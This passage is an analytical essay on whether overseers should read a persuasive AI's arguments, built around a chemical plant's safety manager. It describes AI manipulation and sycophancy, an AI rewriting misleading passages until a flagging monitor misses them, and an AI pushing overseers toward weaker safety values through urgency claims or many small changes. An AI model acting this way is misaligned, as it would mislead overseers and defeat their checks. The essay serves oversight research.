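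The evidence on warnings against flattery is more worrying. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". A manager already tired of false alarms might find it just as hard to discount an AI that agrees with them.

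### Better judgement or more distrust

The chatbot in the DISARM experiment always had a harmful goal, so the experiment can't show whether flags help people separate good advice from bad. Someone who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have looked perfectly protected, because their beliefs wouldn't have changed. A warning that makes people discount everything protects them in much the same way as refusing to read.

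Psychologists separate these effects with a measure of discernment:

d′ = z(h) − z(q)

Here h and q are the shares of safe and unsafe plans, respectively, that the manager approves, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A manager with h = 90% and q = 30% has a discernment of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. If a warning lowers h to 70% and q to 10%, discernment is 0.52 + 1.28, still about 1.8. The manager has become more cautious but no better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

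Caution alone can still improve decisions. In the worked model, the better filter changed h and q by the same amounts. This helped when an unsafe plan did 10 times as much harm as a safe one did good, but not when it did only twice as much. When it did 100 times as much, refusing to read was still best. If warnings made the manager reject every plan, the plant would get the same result as if the manager had refused to read, but the manager would have spent time reading.

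Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning weakened accurate arguments. They found no significant fall in trust in generative AI, which suggests the warning didn't make people distrust AI in general. But someone can keep trusting AI in general and still discount everything one chatbot writes. The reduction in persuasion also didn't clearly vary across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. If the warning had improved people's judgement, it might have weakened the emotional appeals more.

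The other two studies don't settle the question either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and estimated that disclosing its instructions reduced its influence on all 60 policies. People seem to have discounted its arguments in general rather than just the weak ones, though the study didn't separate good arguments from bad. In the DISARM study, people rated how far AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, before the conversation and again after learning of the hidden goal. The average fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7 among those who had seen flags and hardly changed among the others, so some of the distrust spread to AI in general.

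The best evidence on good arguments comes from Costello and colleagues, whose AI argued against conspiracy theories. Telling 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly reduce its effect. The researchers designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they would probably have noticed a loss as large as the one in the political experiments. Warnings may weaken good arguments less, but this warning didn't mention selective evidence, and beliefs about facts may respond differently from political opinions.

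Experiments that mix right and wrong advice test discernment more directly, and their results conflict:

- *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave 400 people good and bad advice from GPT-4o equally often. A reminder to verify the advice helped them to accept the good and reject the bad on logic questions, but not when they estimated quantities. Highlighting words the model was unsure of tended to reduce reliance on both good and bad advice.
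- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave students a short text about ChatGPT's limits before they solved puzzles with its help. They accepted 48.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they rejected 36.8% of its right answers, compared with 19.1%. By the formula above, discernment fell from about 0.73 to 0.37, though with only 36 students this is a very rough estimate.
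- Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, told some people to stay sceptical of an AI's advice on classifying images. According to Paderborn University, this tended to make their performance worse.

Teaching people to recognise specific tricks may work better than telling them to be sceptical. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that practice with common misinformation techniques improved discernment without making people more distrustful in general. Most of that research used fixed material, such as social media posts, which can't adapt to the reader.

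The plant's warning could therefore request a specific check, such as "Look up which parts the three sensors share," instead of general caution. That check would be unlikely to get a safe plan rejected, because the drawings would support the plan. But someone has to think of the check in advance.

### What a stronger author can get past the labels

Labelling some content can make unlabelled content more believable. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people true and false social media posts, some with AI-generated images. When the AI images were labelled, people believed fewer of the claims that came with them, both false and true. They also became more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images. Average discernment between true and false claims fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41. People treated the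 labels as a sign of whether a claim was true, although the labels indicated only where the image came from.

Explaining a labelling system to readers may not stop them from trusting unlabelled passages more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items made unlabelled ones more credible, even after participants learned how the labelling worked. At the plant, a flag on flattery on page four might make the manager more confident in the eleven false alarms reported on page one.

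The false alarms might never get flagged, because the statements about them are true. DISARM highlights phrases that contain a tactic, so it can't highlight an omission, and a label that marks false claims would miss it too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a model instructed to be accurate still somewhat raised belief in conspiracies, apparently by using accurate information deceptively.

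Flagging more passages would catch more manipulation but also produce more false alarms. Suppose one of the 100 passages in the AI's case is misleading, and the labeller catches 90% of misleading passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The manager would see about six flags, five of them wrong. After a few such cases, the manager might stop looking at flags, just as the plant's operators might stop taking pressure alarms seriously. The experiments covered single sessions, so they can't show how quickly this would happen.

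A more capable AI could also use tactics that nobody has catalogued, or keep rewriting a misleading passage until it isn't flagged. If the labeller had a 90% chance of catching each misleading draft, independent of the others, an AI that wrote ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. An AI that never saw the labeller's results could still learn to avoid flags. If flagged cases won fewer approvals, training on those approvals would gradually favour writing that doesn't get flagged, including manipulation that the labeller can't recognise.

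The DISARM paper warns of creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that exposes manipulation but reassures people that they can safely keep talking. It suggests that the safest response may sometimes be to switch to another AI or stop using the system. A plant could send the flags to a second engineer, who would decide whether the manager should read the case. If the engineer withheld it, the manager would not have to try to disregard it, but a false flag could keep a sound argument from them.

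## Moral and philosophical arguments that no one can check

If the AI leaves a shared pipe out of its case for a new shutdown rule, the chemical plant's safety manager can at least find the pipe on a drawing. For some moral and philosophical arguments, overseers have no such record to check.

Suppose the plant makes a medicine, and every needless shutdown leaves some patients without it for a few days. The plant treats approving an unsafe plan as 100 times as bad as approving a safe one is good. The AI gets all the engineering right, but argues that the plant's values are wrong and the figure should be 3, because the plant gives too little weight to patients it fails to supply compared with people it might injure. The overseers can measure how many patients miss a dose, but not how much more a company owes to the people it endangers than to the people it could help.

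The answer would affect every later decision. In the worked model, refusing to read was the best choice when the loss from an unsafe plan was set at 100, and reading the full text was best when it was set at 3. An AI that won this argument would also remove the manager's reason for not reading its technical arguments.

Testing how easily the manager can be misled about values is also hard. Engineers can supply old plans that they know to be unsafe, but nobody has a list of moral claims that are known to be false but that a thoughtful person might accept. The plant could have the AI argue for claims that almost everyone rejects, such as that slavery was acceptable. People would resist those much harder than a claim they were unsure about, so the test would underestimate how easily the manager can be misled.

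### Being argued into anything

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason for refusing. He once read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that finding an argument about ancient history convincing showed nothing about whether it was true, and decided to accept what archaeology professors believe.

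In the worked model's terms, Alexander's h and q are equal on this subject. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI's moral claim is right. If the AI could argue just as convincingly for a false claim, the manager should still put the chance at 5% after reading the AI's argument. If false claims convinced the manager half as often as true ones, the figure should rise to about 10%. It would reach 50% only if true claims convinced the manager 19 times as often as false ones.

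Alexander ignores arguments only when they are notoriously deceptive and in fields he doesn't know well, but he thinks people who are easy to out-argue are right to reject any belief that sounds weird. An overseer facing a much more capable AI may be easy to out-argue on almost every subject.

Convincing arguments can mislead experts too. A law student who commented on the essay had studied Buck v. Bell, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, so it isn't clear whether Butler had a better argument or just wasn't persuaded by the others.

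Alexander could defer to the professors, but moral philosophers disagree about many of the questions an AI might raise, so an overseer who ignores the AI keeps whatever values they already have. Alexander admits that the same habit protects false beliefs, since in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

### An AI that is sincere and wrong

Christiano worried about arguments that make an overseer stop cooperating, but an AI that shares its overseer's aims could also do great damage if it is persuasive and mistaken. Suppose a developer wants an AI that is good at moral philosophy. An obvious method is to pay philosophers to rate arguments the AI writes. This rewards arguments that persuade philosophers, which may not be correct. The AI could end up with badly mistaken principles and very persuasive arguments for them.

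Safeguards against dishonesty would help little here. A perfect lie detector would find no lies, the AI's logs would contain no hidden test results, and a second copy of the AI might make the same mistake.

The developer could penalise the AI whenever it persuaded someone of a provably false claim. That might make it less persuasive when it was wrong about mathematics, but nobody knows whether this would carry over to ethics, where there are few proofs. The AI might instead learn to be careful only where someone could check its claims.

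### The moral cost of refusing

A rule against reading an AI's moral arguments also keeps overseers from reading the correct ones. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill's warning that a silenced opinion may be true, and that anyone who denies this assumes they can't be wrong.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out that nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, such as oppressing people for their race or religion, or torturing prisoners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. We may be making one now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered, and we may make another by neglecting the welfare of conscious digital minds. People tend to correct the mistakes they least mind correcting, so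 those that remain are probably the ones they would most resist hearing about, and a refusal rule would help keep them in place.

The essay goes much further than asking people to read. It argues that they should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and revise their values, on six conditions:

- People have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from studying their internal workings.
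- The AIs are skilled at philosophy, want to find moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
- They don't try to make their current values permanent.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
- They have already decided well when less was at stake, for instance in running a company, and people have spent a period making important decisions in consultation with them.

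The condition about philosophical skill is the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but this would partly measure how well the AIs persuade philosophers. The essay also argues that a human veto would make decisions worse, just as a beginner's veto would make Magnus Carlsen's chess worse. But anyone can confirm Carlsen's skill by counting his wins, and there is no comparable record for moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics is harder to verify than many subjects and leaves the solution to a later essay.

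Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to listen to AIs too little, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. This could be true even if AI is also too persuasive, because people may accept moral arguments that suit them and ignore those that would require a sacrifice. The manager, who is tired of false alarms, might easily accept an argument for fewer shutdowns. If people are this selective, reading AI arguments would correct fewer moral mistakes than the history in the essay suggests, and overseers should be most suspicious of conclusions that are convenient for themselves, their company or the AI.

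### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

An overseer might also refuse to read because they feel sure that their values are right. In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke showed that a similar line of thought leads somewhere absurd. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, illustrates it with a bicycle:

1. You know that your bike is in your backyard.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
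3. So you know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. You want above all to avoid a false belief about the bike, so you should resolve now not to do anything that you know would give you one.
5. So you should resolve now to ignore any evidence that the bike is gone.

You would then ignore a neighbour who saw no bike in the yard, and even the police calling to say they had found it on the edge of town. If you start instead from the belief that our safety values are right, the same reasoning seems to justify never listening to an argument against them.

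The standard reply, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave in 1973, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* explains this with a simple model in which you know something only if you are at least 95% confident of it. If you are 96% confident that the bike is in the yard, a call from the police will lower your confidence well below 95%. You then no longer know that the bike is there, so you no longer know that the call is misleading.

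Kripke answered that the paradox concerns a resolution made before the police call, while you still know where the bike is. A refusal rule is a resolution of this kind.

Beddor's solution is to distinguish ignoring evidence from avoiding it. The solution draws on a puzzle in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this at midnight, so you can't rationally intend to drink it. For the same reason, you can't rationally intend to ignore a police call that you will have good reason to believe.

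Avoiding evidence is usually irrational, because a good reasoner can expect free information to help. But Beddor thinks avoiding it is reasonable for people who expect to respond badly to it, such as someone who knows they believe too much of what they read on BuzzFeed. It may also be reasonable for people who give extra weight to the worst outcome, though philosophers disagree about whether that much caution is rational.

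A manager who can't judge the AI's moral arguments has a better case for not reading them than for reading them and resolving not to be persuaded. This inability justifies ignoring only that AI, and only until the manager finds a way to tell its good arguments from its bad ones. If the manager refused by assuming that any argument against their own view is misleading, the same reasoning would justify ignoring everybody. A manager who refuses only because they can't judge the AI's arguments can still read what human philosophers have written about duties to patients, which reduces the moral downside of refusing.

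Some philosophers defend a limited form of dogmatism. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that you can know an argument's conclusion is false without finding the flaw. People know that things move, even though few can say what is wrong with the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing does. An amateur who can't answer an argument may reasonably assume that an expert could.

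This would let the manager dismiss a brilliant case for poisoning the town. It doesn't help the manager decide whether the figure should be 100 or 3, because the manager never knew that 100 was right. Fantl also admits to saying little about how people can tell when they know something. Experts are less reassuring too if the AI can out-argue them, because they might fail to find a flaw even if there was one.

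McCormick argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that it can be worth engaging with claims you know are false, particularly when harmful beliefs are spreading. At the plant, a colleague who can write a reply would be better suited to this than the manager who has to decide.

### Waiting before acting

The manager could read the AI's argument but wait six months before changing the plant's safety values. The AI's influence might fade by then, as it did after the contests with expert persuaders, but a belief the manager still holds after six months may be false. The wait is more useful if the manager spends it looking for rebuttals, as Alexander did.

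An AI could make its case once, six months before it needed the decision, or it could keep arguing throughout that time. Suppose each message moves the manager 10 points towards the AI's view, and that effect halves every month. After six months, a single message would have almost no effect. With a new message every month, the total effect would build up to nearly 20 points just after each one.

The rule would therefore have to stop the AI from raising the subject during the wait, including in the reports and summaries it writes for the manager. This is hard if the manager relies on the AI every day, because people would have strong reasons to trust such an AI, as *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues.

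The AI could also argue that patients will die during the wait, and it might be right. If the rule allows exceptions for urgent cases, the AI has a reason to present every case as urgent. If the rule allows no exceptions, the plant has to accept some harm whenever the AI is right.

### Asking for several independent routes

Overseers could adopt a rule of acting on a moral argument only if several independent routes lead to the same conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments hand power to AIs only if the leading models from different companies agree on the plan, with people and other AIs checking that the models haven't colluded. Requiring agreement is mainly meant to stop one company from promoting its own interests.

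Agreement between models is weaker protection against an honest mistake, because models that learned from the same texts may make the same errors. A patient AI could make shared errors more likely by publishing arguments that other companies later used as training data.

The manager would do better with sources that the AI can't have influenced, such as books older than the AI, or people from different moral traditions who haven't read its case. Choosing these sources before learning what the AI concluded would also help, because a capable AI could probably find a respected philosopher to support almost any view.

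Alexander's experience with rival cranks suggests another test. The manager could read equally polished cases for setting the figure at 3, 100 and 1,000. If all three seemed right, the manager would know not to rely on being convinced by any of them. Different models should write the cases, since an AI that favoured 3 could deliberately write weak cases for 100 and 1,000.

But a new moral insight may have only one good argument behind it at first, and a manager who insisted on several would reject it.

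### Changing beliefs but not irreversible decisions

Another option is to let the manager agree with the AI but do nothing irreversible on that basis. The manager could give patients more weight when scheduling maintenance but leave the shutdown rule alone, because nobody can undo an explosion. Bentham's Bulldog similarly wants any early transfer of power to AIs to be reversible through a legal process much like a constitutional convention.

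A patient AI could get around this by proposing many small changes. If each of 20 changes has an independent 95% chance of being easy to undo, there is a 36% chance that all of them are. The plant would need to review the combined effect of the changes as well as each one.

A persuaded manager might also decide that changing the shutdown rule was reversible after all, or call a trial a success because it met their new values. The plant would be safer if it wrote down in advance what counts as reversible and as a success, and had someone who hasn't read the AI's argument apply those standards.

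Leaving things as they are can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies for lack of medicine. Bentham's Bulldog objects to treating human control as the safe default, because people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods.

The value of waiting depends on what the manager could learn in the meantime. Suppose the manager has good reason to be 90% confident that the AI is right about an irreversible change. The change would do one unit of good a year for 50 years if the AI is right, and one unit of harm a year if it is wrong. Acting now gains 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 units on average. Waiting a year would raise this to 0.9 × 49 = 44.1 if the manager knew by then whether the AI was right, but lower it to 0.9 × 49 − 0.1 × 49 = 39.2 if the manager had learned nothing.

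The manager may well be no wiser about a moral question after a year. One way to improve the odds is to spend that year talking to the patients and workers whose interests the AI proposes to weigh differently.
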